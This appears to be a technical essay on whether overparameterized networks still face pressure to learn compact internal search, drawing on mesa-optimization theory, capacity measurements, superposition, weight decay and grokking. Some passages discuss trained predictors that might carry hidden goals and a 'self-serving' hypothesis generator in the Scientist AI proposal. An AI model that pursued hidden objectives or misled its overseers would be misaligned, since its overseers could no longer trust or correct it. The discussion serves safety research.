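# Does overparameterization remove the pressure on neural networks to learn compact search procedures?

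## The compression argument for learned search and the objection from spare parameters

A neural network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than its task requires. AI safety researchers ask whether a trained network finds its answers by searching, which means comparing possible answers and picking one, or by applying a large stock of rules learned in training. One well-known argument for expecting search assumes that training favours compact solutions. An overparameterized network may never need a compact solution, so the argument could fail for very large networks.

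The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Most of them are weights, each of which scales one value inside the network before the network adds it to others. Training usually begins with random parameters. An algorithm runs the network on training examples and computes the training loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the desired ones. Gradient descent then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss, moves every parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats the process many times. No programmer specifies how the network should arrive at its answers. Quite different internal procedures can reach the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one the network learns.

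A heuristic is a stored rule that gives good answers in a limited range of cases without comparing candidates, such as "recapture when the opponent takes a piece" in chess. Learned search is a procedure inside a trained network that generates or compares candidate answers and selects by a criterion. A chess network would be searching if it considered several legal moves, worked out the likely replies and chose the move with the best outcome. A large enough collection of heuristics may produce the same moves, so the two can look identical from their moves alone.

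### From complex policies to search

The standard statement of the argument comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A trained network that fits this description is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" means below, as the opposite of "meta"), and the training process that produced it is the base optimizer. The definition depends on how a system works internally, not on its results. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the optimizer is the person who designed it, because the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

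The compression argument concerns tasks on which good performance requires a complex policy, where a policy is the full mapping from situations to responses. It assumes that base optimizers are generally biased toward learned algorithms of low complexity. All else being equal, training should therefore tend toward a compressed form of the complex policy. A search procedure is one such form, because the parameters need to store only a method for finding good responses, and the network computes the responses when it runs. If the procedure can also discover at run time which features of its surroundings matter, the parameters need not store that information either.

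Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the point with a network that receives a maze and must output a path from start to finish. Its training data contain only one maze, which is long and complicated. The network could succeed by storing every turn, or by storing a general method for finding paths and applying it to the input maze.

Some invented numbers make the comparison concrete. Suppose the correct path passes T junctions with two exits each. Listing the turns then takes T bits, one per junction. A general path-finder takes some fixed number of bits, c, which does not depend on the length of the maze. Once T exceeds c the path-finder is the shorter description, and a training process with a strong enough preference for short descriptions would arrive at it, even though nothing in the data calls for solving a second maze. With n unrelated mazes of the same length the list grows to nT bits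 while the path-finder still costs c. (A path-finder need not be a search in the full sense. Keeping one hand on the wall gets a walker out of many mazes, and that rule compares no routes.)

How much compression search offers depends on the task. Simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so search has nothing to compress there. It also can't compress a classifier trained on random noise, because the answers follow no pattern. Search offers much more compression in chess, Go and shogi, which have enormous numbers of positions, because a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, plays well in all of them. The strongest programs for these games in 2019 used this strategy, but programmers had written the search by hand and training supplied only the heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues presented theoretical considerations but no experiments, and they expected mesa-optimization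 mainly in systems more advanced than those of their day. Experiments with task diversity are more directly relevant to a separate argument in their paper, a toy model of how training should divide its effort over many different task instances.

The number of bits needed to specify a solution in a given code is its description length. A standard way to turn a preference for short descriptions into mathematics is the minimum description length principle, which scores a hypothesis h on data D by the sum

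L(h) + L(D | h),

where L(h) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | h) is the length of whatever remains to be specified about the data once the hypothesis is known. Storing the answers outright makes L(h) large and L(D | h) nearly zero. A compact rule that gives the same answers keeps the remainder just as small for a much lower L(h). Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply this principle to neural networks and explain their well-documented tendency toward simple functions as a trade-off between the two costs. One consequence of the sum is that a complicated hypothesis becomes easier to justify as the data grow, because L(h) is a single payment and the savings recur with every example.

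This accounting supports the premise that networks prefer simple functions, but it does not establish that they learn search, because description length depends on the code. A path-finder is short as a computer program, in which a loop can reuse the same few instructions, but it may not be as short when encoded in a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues noticed this gap. They found it plausible that the shortest source code for a task could be an optimizer, ruled out optimizers in a model that only looks up a separate answer for each input, and said that realistic training was a less clear case.

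### Where the pressure to compress comes from

Compression pressure is anything in training that favours solutions that need less information in the weights over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger and colleagues name three sources of it: limited model capacity, explicit penalties or architectural constraints, and implicit bias.

A network's capacity is the amount of information its weights can store, which limits the complexity of the functions it can represent. If a network is too small to hold a separate heuristic for every case, each heuristic uses capacity that could have held another. Replacing a thousand heuristics with one shared procedure frees that capacity, so the network handles more cases correctly and the loss falls. Gradient descent therefore needs no bias toward simplicity to produce compression here.

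With explicit penalties, by contrast, the designer adds a term or rule that penalizes large or numerous parameters regardless of the loss. The most familiar is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Architectural constraints have a related effect. Weight-sharing uses the same parameters in several places, which leaves fewer independent numbers to set, and sparse connections remove some parameters altogether.

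Implicit bias, also called implicit regularization, is a preference among equally good fits that comes from the training procedure or the architecture rather than from a penalty term. Hubinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which neural networks were more likely to fit their training data with a simple function than a complicated one, even without regularization.

Evolution faces a pressure toward compression that ordinary deep learning lacks. It selects DNA, which determines the structure of a brain only indirectly, so a limited genome has to specify a much more elaborate organ. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, without this bottleneck. The comparison with evolution is popular in this literature, partly because humans are the standard example of searchers produced by a simpler optimization process, but this difference weakens the comparison where compression is concerned.

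### The objection, and two meanings of "overparameterized"

Suppose a network has a capacity of C bits, a search procedure takes up S bits in its weights, and a collection of heuristics that does equally well on the training data takes up H bits. The compression argument requires S to be smaller than H. If C is between S and H, the network has room for the search but not the heuristics, so gradient descent can reach the lowest loss only by learning the search or something similarly compact. If C exceeds H, both fit and give the same loss, so the capacity limit no longer favors the search.

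Abundant parameters remove the capacity limit as a source of pressure to compress, so the compression argument for learned search must rest on explicit penalties and implicit bias. This objection shows only that a network's size is no longer a reason to expect search. The network may still learn search rather than store heuristics.

Research on superposition gives the objection some support. Researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the internal workings of neural networks, that simple networks trained on toy tasks often represent more features than they have neurons, which they call superposition. A count of neurons can therefore understate how many separate rules a network can store. However, their first results came from training with unlimited data, where a network cannot memorize its examples, and they noted that overfitting was still poorly understood.

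Extra capacity can also favour learned search, because a larger network can express more algorithms and search is among the more elaborate ones. Hubinger and colleagues count this in favour of mesa-optimizers, provided that training gives some advantage to finding them. They connect it with reachability, meaning whether training can arrive at a given algorithm. Gradient descent moves by small local steps, so it reaches a search procedure only if performance improves more or less steadily along the way. This may not happen, since a network may have to contain much of a search algorithm before the loss falls at all. Additional parameters could open a path to search while also removing the need to learn it.

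Whether C exceeds H is often hidden behind the word "overparameterized", which has at least two uses. By the data yardstick, a network is overparameterized if it has more parameters than it would need to reproduce the training answers one by one, using no pattern in them. By the compact-solution yardstick, it is overparameterized if it has more parameters than the shortest general solution to the task occupies. A network can exceed either and fall short of the other. The maze shows how, if one supposes for illustration that a path-finder costs 5,000 bits:

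| Capacity of the network | Junctions in the one training maze | Does the list of turns fit? | Does the path-finder fit? | Result of the capacity limit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 bits | 1,000 | yes | no | the list |
| 20,000 bits | 50,000 | no | yes | the path-finder |
| 1,000,000 bits | 50,000 | yes | yes | undetermined |

The network with 3,000 bits can memorize its maze but has no room for a procedure that would solve a new one. The network with 20,000 bits has room for the procedure but can't memorize its longer maze. Many people would call this network overparameterized, since it has four times the space that the path-finder needs, yet the capacity limit still forces compression as strongly as it can. Only the network in the last row has room for both solutions, as the objection assumes. Applying the objection to a real model therefore requires estimating how much its parameters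 can store and how much space its training data, or the heuristics that would cover them, take up.

### Inference networks and the Scientist AI proposal

The question matters in practice for inference networks, which are trained to output approximate Bayesian answers directly. This approach, also called amortized inference, does most of the computation during training so that each later answer takes little. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes an ambitious system of this kind, the Scientist AI, as a safer alternative to AI agents. Its world model generates causal theories that explain observed data, giving exponentially less weight to theories with longer descriptions. Its inference machine, a neural network, takes a question and returns the probability of an answer, averaged over the plausible theories. The system is supposed to have no goals,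 just as the laws of physics have none, and people could use it to advance science or to veto dangerous actions by other AI systems.

The inference network in this plan trains on synthetic examples that the world model generates, with no fixed limit on their number. According to the proposal, developers can therefore use "as large a network as we can afford" and always gain accuracy. Such a network could far exceed the compact-solution yardstick without ever exceeding the data yardstick, since new questions never run out. This is close to the second row of the table, where the capacity limit still favors compact procedures. The proposal gives the example of Go, whose rules fill one page of code, while strong play needs a comparatively large network. The compression argument predicts search for tasks like this, which pair a short description of the world with an endless variety of questions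 about it. But search also uses computation at run time, and *inner search processes are not compute efficient*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that this extra computation outweighs the saving in length.

If training produces internal search, there is less reason to be confident that a trained predictor will have no hidden goals. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that predictors with hidden aims make up an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors, and illustrated this with Go. If about one move in a hundred is good, and a player needs about a hundred good moves to win, random play succeeds with probability 0.01 to the power 100, or 10 to the minus 200. This calculation assumes that moves are chosen independently, but one compact search procedure can supply all hundred, just as one path-finding procedure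 can supply every turn in a maze. Goals that relied on such a procedure would need far less coincidence than the calculation suggests. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later formal version of the argument, assumes that dangerous predictors are rare, arguing that harm would require coordinated errors across many queries. It adds that training must never select predictors for the effects of their answers on the world, so that nothing steers training toward the dangerous ones. How safe the assumption is therefore depends partly on what training does favour, including compact search.

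A network can search without pursuing goals in the world. Someone who sees wet grass may compare rain, snow and a sprinkler and settle on the most likely cause. A network that did this internally would be searching, with fit to the evidence as its criterion. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program that prefers winning meets this definition, but a classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities does not. The Scientist AI is designed to include something like search. In the 2026 version, a component called the Explainer proposes statements relevant to a question, and the predictor evaluates them and averages over the results. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the plan, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues accept that the part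 that generates hypotheses may sometimes be misleading or even self-serving, as long as the part that estimates probabilities stays neutral.

Hubinger and colleagues were also careful about this step. They were concerned about optimization toward a coherent, unsafe objective, and they assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have one. In a footnote they called this assumption reasonable but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having such an objective. They did give one reason why search and goals might be closely linked in a predictor. Humans often act as optimizers, so a system that predicts humans well probably has some machinery for reasoning about optimization, which it could reuse to do its own optimizing. The Scientist AI has to predict people and other agents, including their plans and deceptions, so it would need such machinery even if its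 designers succeeded in giving it no preferences.

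## How much a network can store: parameters against data, tasks and heuristics

A limit on capacity forces a network to compress only when the heuristics for its task need more room than the weights provide. Suppose a task contains T different situations, each with its own heuristic of b bits, and a network can store α bits in each of its P parameters. The whole collection fits if

T × b ≤ α × P.

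A network with a billion parameters that stores about 3.6 bits in each can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 360,000 heuristics if a typical one takes up 10,000 bits. A task with 100,000 situations, each with its own heuristic, would use about 28% of that storage, so the capacity limit would not push training to merge any heuristics. A task with ten million situations would need 100 billion bits, about 28 times what the network can hold. Gradient descent would then have to leave most situations without a heuristic or find a shorter way to handle them.

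With ten million situations, the network has an average of 360 bits for each. A search procedure could fit within that limit, but so could 360,000 broader heuristics that each covered 28 situations. The inequality gives the point at which a separate heuristic for each situation no longer fits, but it gives no reason to expect search rather than coarser rules beyond that point.

Researchers have measured α, but the figure of 10,000 bits per heuristic is only a guess. If each heuristic took 1,000 bits, ten times as many would fit.

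### Measurements of bits per parameter

The figure of 3.6 bits comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small language models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each string had 64 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704.

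After training, Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits it would take to write down the strings using the model's predictions. A string the model predicts perfectly takes almost no bits, while one it has never seen takes all 704. The total saving is the amount the model has stored. The models stored small sets completely, but past a certain number of strings the total stopped growing, and the researchers took this maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored at most 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 strings.

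Across sixteen combinations of depth and width, networks stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so most of the added precision was evidently not used for storage. Individual models with 16-bit parameters ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter. These numbers are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the weights that would store the most.

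Other measurements are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared a thousand times. Rounding the finished weights to 4-bit numbers cut this to 0.7. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the published estimates as 2 to 4 bits. But Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to small two-layer models and measured 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models had to memorize a single random label for each short input instead of a whole string, which may account for some of the difference.

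| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Heuristics of 10,000 bits that fit in a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 360,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 200,000 |
| Song and Ye | 0.785 | 78,500 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 70,000 |

Ten million situations exceed the network's capacity under all of these estimates. The smaller task is less clear, since its 100,000 heuristics fit comfortably within that capacity under the first two estimates and exceed it under the last two.

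### Circuits that share neurons

These experiments measured recall of strings, but a heuristic must detect when it applies and then compute a response. Researchers call the part of a network that carries out one such computation a circuit. If every circuit needed its own neurons, a network would run out of neurons long before it ran out of parameters.

Suppose a network has a billion parameters in seven square weight matrices, each connecting one layer of 12,000 neurons to the next. Suppose also that each heuristic is a small network of the same depth with 20 neurons per layer. It has 400 weights in each matrix, or 2,800 in total, which hold about 10,000 bits at 3.6 bits per weight. If each heuristic needs its own neurons, only 600 fit. Together they use 1.7 million weights, and nearly all of the rest would connect neurons of different heuristics and have to stay at zero.

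Superposition lets a layer store more features than it has neurons. A network can represent a feature, such as "this sentence is in French", as a direction in the space of its neurons' values. A space with 12,000 dimensions has only 12,000 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Because nearly perpendicular directions overlap slightly, reading one feature also picks up a little of any others that are present, an error called interference. If only a few features are present at a time, interference stays small, and the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

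Computing with stored features takes more room than storing them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) studies a layer that receives m yes-or-no features and computes, for every pair, whether both are present. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, so the number of neurons grows with the square of m. The paper instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron switches on when at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives the answer for that pair, because the other features that activate these neurons mostly differ from one neuron to the next. The number of neurons then grows only with the square root of m, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the input features are in superposition.

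Hänni and colleagues extended the design to deep networks by adding an error-correcting layer after each computing layer, which doubles the depth. A network of width d can then imitate a logical circuit of width about d to the power 1.5. For a width of 12,000 neurons, the circuit's width would be about 1.3 million, ignoring factors that may matter at practical sizes. The result also covers only yes-or-no features, of which only a few can be active at once, and they noted that features in real networks may not all be like this.

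Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to prove a limit in the other direction. Suppose one architecture must be able to put m features into any order, depending on its weights. There are m! orders (m × (m − 1) × ... × 1), and each needs a different setting of the weights. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which grows roughly as m log m. For a million features this is about 18.5 million bits, or some 5 million parameters at 3.6 bits each. A similar limit applies to computing arbitrary pairs of features, so a layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit also constructed error-free networks that come close to this limit.

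The counting argument applies to a whole family of tasks, so it only shows that some orders need this many bits. An order with a pattern, such as a simple reversal, may need very few. The limit also doesn't apply to the all-pairs task studied by Hänni and colleagues, because it is a single fixed task and the weights don't have to record which pairs to compute. Unrelated heuristics are like an arbitrary order because each adds information that the weights must hold. Heuristics that all follow from one rule are more like the reversal, and a network could save room by learning the rule.

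### The cost of interference

In Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel considered how to pack many small networks into a large one. They concluded that the number that fits depends on the small networks' total parameter count and not on their neuron count. Their error calculation for networks with several layers turned out to be wrong. A later post, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected the construction and kept the main conclusion. It puts the maximum number of circuits at roughly

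T_max ≈ D² / (z² × d²),

where D is the width of the large network, d is the width of each circuit and z is the number of circuits active on one input. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

With D = 12,000 and d = 20, the formula gives 360,000 circuits if one is active at a time. This matches the storage accounting because both calculations amount to dividing the network's parameters by the parameters of one circuit. If ten circuits are active at once, the limit drops to 3,600. At about 25 active circuits, it drops to 600, the number that would fit if each circuit had its own neurons, so sharing neurons no longer increases capacity.

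The limit falls because circuits interfere with each other. The construction spreads each circuit neuron over several neurons of the large network, so an active circuit puts small unwanted signals into inactive circuits that share neurons with it. In the next layer, the weights of those inactive circuits carry the signals back into the active ones as noise, so the noise depends on the total number of circuits, not just the number in use. Without correction, the noise would grow at every layer by a factor of about √(T × d / D), or about 2.4 for 3,600 circuits.

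The construction avoids most of this growth because its neurons output zero whenever their input is negative. The inputs to inactive circuits are far enough below zero that small disturbances don't switch them on, so noise can pass only through neurons that active circuits are using. The noise still accumulates across layers. For 3,600 circuits, ten of them active, the formula gives a typical error of about 0.3 times the signal at the second layer and nearly 0.8 times at the seventh, again without constants. Noise can't accumulate this way in a network with only one layer of computation, so results from very shallow test models are a poor guide to deeper networks.

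*Rotations in Superposition* tested the framework by setting a network's weights by hand so that its circuits performed rotations. According to a comment published with it, the method worked when T × (d/D)² stayed below 0.004. In the example, this limit would allow 1,440 circuits, which is more than the 600 possible without sharing but a small fraction of 360,000. The comment also said that the limit leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough for a laptop.

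All of these results concern weights that someone designed, and training may not find them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), makes this point and describes experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a simple function to each of 100 inputs. Trained to minimize squared error, the network handled half of the inputs well and ignored the rest. Trained to minimize the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it used five to seven neurons for each input and each neuron for ten to twelve inputs. Whether a network's spare parameters hold additional heuristics may therefore depend on the loss function.

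The figure of 360,000 heuristics is best read as an upper limit. If a network uses several heuristics on each input, the capacity limit may start to favour compression once the network has stored a few thousand.

### Training data per parameter

A language model's storage capacity can be far smaller than its training data. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model in its Llama 3 family, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. Most of any text is predictable from general patterns, and a model needs to store only the rest. If, for illustration, the rest is one bit per token, the data contain 15 trillion bits that a model could reproduce only by memorizing them, about 520 times what this model can store. The table compares this model with two hypothetical larger ones trained on the same data.

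| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Storage at 3.6 bits per parameter | Bits to memorize, relative to storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (Llama 3) | 1,875 | 29 billion bits | 520 times |
| 100 billion (hypothetical) | 150 | 360 billion bits | 42 times |
| 1 trillion (hypothetical) | 15 | 3.6 trillion bits | 4 times |

Morris and colleagues estimate that all contemporary language models are trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter. A model in this range can't fit all its data by storing it. The trillion-parameter model would come much closer, and it could store nearly all its data if only a quarter of a bit per token had to be memorized. Very large models need correspondingly more data to keep their capacity clearly below what storing all of it would require.

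Morris and colleagues also trained small models on web-text datasets of different sizes and measured how much each model stored about its particular training passages, as opposed to language in general. The amount rose with dataset size until the model was full, then fell while performance on new text began to improve. They suggested that a model that can't store every passage separately has to share information between passages, and they offered this as an explanation of double descent, in which test performance worsens before it improves. With the largest datasets, their models completed training passages almost exactly as often as passages they had never seen.

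A model may still memorize a large part of its data. Allen-Zhu and Li predicted that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Such facts, like people's birthdays, follow no rule, so a search procedure can't replace them. Storing them also leaves a language model less capacity for heuristics than its parameter count implies.

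A network that can memorize its training data won't necessarily do so. Song and Ye trained small networks on division modulo a prime number, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They trained the networks on half of all possible problems and tested them on the other half. With the prime 113, the training half contains 6,328 problems, and memorizing their answers takes about 43,000 bits, or some 55,000 parameters at the capacity that Song and Ye measured. For this prime and several others, the smallest networks that solved both halves had slightly fewer parameters than memorizing would require, so they must have found something more compact than the list of answers, as the capacity argument predicts.

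Over a range of sizes, networks large enough to memorize the answers still solved unseen problems as soon as they solved the training problems. Only larger networks memorized first and generalized later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye compared the time a network takes to memorize random answers with the time it takes to generalize on the real task. Memorization time falls faster than generalization time as networks grow, and the delay began near the size at which the two were equal. The match was approximate, with the predicted size typically about 48% too large. In these networks, then, the capacity to memorize delayed generalization only once memorizing was also fast enough. The task was simple and weight decay was among the settings varied, so the result doesn't show the effect of capacity alone.

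### Problems that never run out

The inference network proposed for the Scientist AI is never overparameterized relative to its data, because its supply of examples is endless, but it can be far larger than a compact solution requires. If the rules of Go fill a page of 3,000 characters, they take about 24,000 bits, and a program that tried every possible continuation would be only a little longer. A billion parameters store 150,000 times as much as that page. The program would never finish running, however, which matters to whether a network could learn anything like it. Trained networks are commonly larger than a compact solution requires, to some degree. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a trained network typically uses far fewer effective dimensions than it has parameters, which is one reason engineers can compress it.

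An endless supply of examples may still contain few distinct situations. Each of the nine squares on a tic-tac-toe board is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Four bits are enough to record the best move in each, so the whole table needs fewer than 79,000 bits, or about 22,000 parameters at 3.6 bits each. A larger network could store the table and play any number of games perfectly. A Go board has 361 points and about 10¹⁷² arrangements, not all of them legal, which is too many for any table. Fresh sampling puts pressure on capacity only when the world model can keep producing situations that existing heuristics don't handle.

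How often each situation occurs also matters. In the task with ten million situations, a network with room for 360,000 heuristics fails on more than 96% of its examples if all situations are equally common, and a compact procedure that handled the rest would lower the loss greatly. Real tasks usually have some situations that are far more common than others. If the second most common situation occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on, the 360,000 most common situations make up about 80% of all examples. The network still gains from compression, but only on the remaining 20%, where each additional situation contributes very little to the loss. This pressure persists throughout training because there are always more situations to cover, but it may be too weak to produce an elaborate procedure that lowers the loss only once most of it is in place.

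A network's spare capacity therefore depends as much on the diversity of its tasks as on its size. A billion-parameter network trained on one domain with 100,000 equally common situations can hold every heuristic it needs. If the domains have no heuristics in common, three still fit, but a fourth brings the total to 400,000 situations and exceeds the network's capacity. The capacity limit then favours whatever the four domains can share. A search procedure that worked in all of them would need to be stored only once, although each domain might still need its own way of generating and judging candidates.

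## Weight decay as a pressure toward shared solutions

Once a network has room for every heuristic its task needs, limited capacity no longer favours a compact solution. Weight decay still could, because it penalises large weights regardless of how much capacity is left.

### The penalty and the update rule

The textbook form of weight decay adds a term to the training loss:

L_λ(w) = L(w) + (λ/2) × ‖w‖²

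Here w stands for all the weights together, ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares (the squared norm), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent then updates the weights by

w ← (1 − ηλ) × w − η × ∇L(w),

where ∇L(w) is the gradient of the original loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Every weight shrinks by the fraction ηλ at each step, so a weight that the training data do nothing to maintain dwindles toward zero.

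Language-model developers mostly train with variants of Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by the typical recent size of that gradient. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the shrinkage as well, and weights with large gradients hardly decay. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) therefore separated the two operations. Its optimizer, AdamW, uses the update

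w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε) − ηλ × w,

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. All weights now shrink at the same rate, although AdamW no longer exactly minimizes the penalized loss above.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight decay of λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for training language models. With that value and a learning rate of 0.0006, a weight that received no gradient would shrink by 0.006% per step and halve in about 11,500 steps.

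### Why sharing lowers the norm

A circuit shared by many examples adds to the squared norm only once, whereas separate circuits each add to it. If a typical weight in the hypothetical heuristics from the capacity calculation has size 0.1, each 2,800-weight heuristic has a squared norm of 28, and 100,000 of them have a total of 2.8 million. A single procedure that gave the same answers would lower the penalty if its squared norm were below 2.8 million.

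Rare situations make the difference larger. The training loss is an average over examples, so a heuristic for a rare situation lowers it only a little. If the situation makes up a fraction p of the examples, and the heuristic lowers the loss there by s, storing it lowers the penalized loss only if

p × s > (λ/2) × N,

where N is the heuristic's squared norm. Suppose that s is 5, that λ is 0.00001, and that the 100,000 situations are equally common, so p is also 0.00001. The left side is 0.00005 and the right side is 0.00014. None of the heuristics is worth storing, even though a billion-parameter network has room for all of them by the more generous estimates of capacity. A procedure that covered every situation would have p = 1, and it would be worth storing with a squared norm of up to a million, about 36,000 times that of one heuristic.

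These numbers are invented, but the inequality doesn't include network size, so spare parameters don't remove this pressure. Under AdamW, the pressure depends less strongly on how often a situation comes up, because Adam enlarges the steps of weights that rarely receive a gradient.

### Whether width weakens the penalty

A wide network might still avoid almost all of this penalty by storing each heuristic as many copies with small weights, whose outputs add up. The penalty squares each weight, so splitting one large weight into several smaller ones with the same sum reduces it. For example, two weights of 0.5 have a squared norm of 0.5, while a single weight of 1 has a squared norm of 1.

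Whether this works depends on depth. Take a path of L layers whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, with no constants added along the way. Multiplying every weight in the path by c multiplies its output by c^L, since the signal grows by a factor of c in each layer. Now replace the path with k parallel copies that each supply 1/k of the output. The weights in each copy must be smaller than the originals by a factor of k^(1/L). If the original path had squared norm N, each copy has N × k^(−2/L), and all the copies together have

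k × N × k^(−2/L) = N × k^(1 − 2/L).

| Layers in the path | Squared norm with 10 copies, relative to one path | With 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 32 |

Splitting a heuristic into many weaker copies lowers its weight decay penalty only when each copy spans a single layer. With two layers, the total penalty is the same for any number of copies, and with more layers, one strong path has a smaller penalty than many weak ones. Width therefore doesn't weaken the penalty on a heuristic stored along a path of two or more layers.

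Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, proved a general version for networks of parallel linear branches. The smallest possible squared norm is proportional to the sum of the branches' strengths, each raised to the power 2/L, which gives the factor above when the branches are equally strong. They also showed that for an ordinary stack of L matrices, the minimum depends only on how strongly the matrices' product passes on each independent direction of its input. The number of directions it passes on is its rank, and once every layer is at least that wide, adding width doesn't change the minimum.

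*Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) shows that, for branches with nonlinear neurons, weight decay promotes a sparse combination in which a few branches contribute most of the output. It leaves open whether the result extends to ordinary networks, where paths share neurons.

Real language models break several of the calculation's assumptions. They contain normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, so shrinking the weights before such a layer may leave the output unchanged. They also have connections that let a signal skip layers, so a heuristic stored in a single block of neurons may pass through only two weight matrices of its own. For a path that short, the calculation predicts no preference between one copy and many. The calculation compares only copies of the same computation. A wider network might find a version of the heuristics, or of the general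 procedure, with a lower weight decay penalty, and the calculation doesn't determine which of the two would gain more.

### Grokking and circuit efficiency

The clearest demonstration that weight decay can favour a shared solution comes from grokking, the delayed generalization that Song and Ye studied in networks of different sizes. Power and colleagues described it in 2021 in small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) trained on tables of arithmetic problems. The networks did no better than chance on unseen problems until long after they had learned the training problems, and weight decay considerably shortened this delay.

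Nanda and colleagues (2023) then worked out what a network had learned by the end of grokking on modular addition. The network represents each number as an angle on a clock face, adds the two angles, and scores each possible answer by how closely its angle matches the total. A few such clocks running at different speeds are enough to identify the right answer for every pair of numbers. This fixed calculation also works for pairs that were not in the training data, so it replaces thousands of stored answers.

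*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. Once a network answers correctly, it can lower its loss further by becoming more confident, which requires larger scores and hence larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large scores with a smaller parameter norm, and the more efficient circuit ends up stronger when the two pressures balance. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorizes first and later shifts to the general solution.

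In a minimal simulation, these ingredients were enough to produce grokking. The two "circuits" were lookup tables whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. The generalizing table needed less norm to produce the same output, but it grew more slowly. When it needed more norm than the other table, test performance never improved. When both tables grew at the same speed, test performance improved without a delay.

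Varma and colleagues then tested the theory on networks trained to add modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible problems. The dimensions they list imply about 226,000 parameters per network. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter in similar small models, and at that rate storing the answers to all 12,769 problems would take about 111,000 parameters. The networks could therefore have memorized the whole task with about half their weights, but with weight decay they still moved to the compact solution. In one randomly chosen run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the parameter norm peaked. The norm then fell, test loss began to improve around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000.

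### The critical dataset size

A memorizing circuit must store more with every new training example, while a generalizing circuit can handle new examples without storing more. The theory therefore predicts a critical dataset size above which generalizing becomes more efficient than memorizing.

Varma and colleagues separately measured the parameter norm needed for memorizing and for generalizing. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on nearly complete sets of problems. The norm needed to reach a given confidence rose with the number of training examples in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones. Results varied widely between random initializations, and some memorizing circuits were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

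The theory also implies that a network should lose a general solution if its training set shrinks. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued to train them on small subsets of the problems. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other problems fell sharply, in many runs to almost zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. They called this ungrokking. The general solution still answered every remaining training problem correctly, but weight decay replaced it with a memorized list because the list now required smaller weights.

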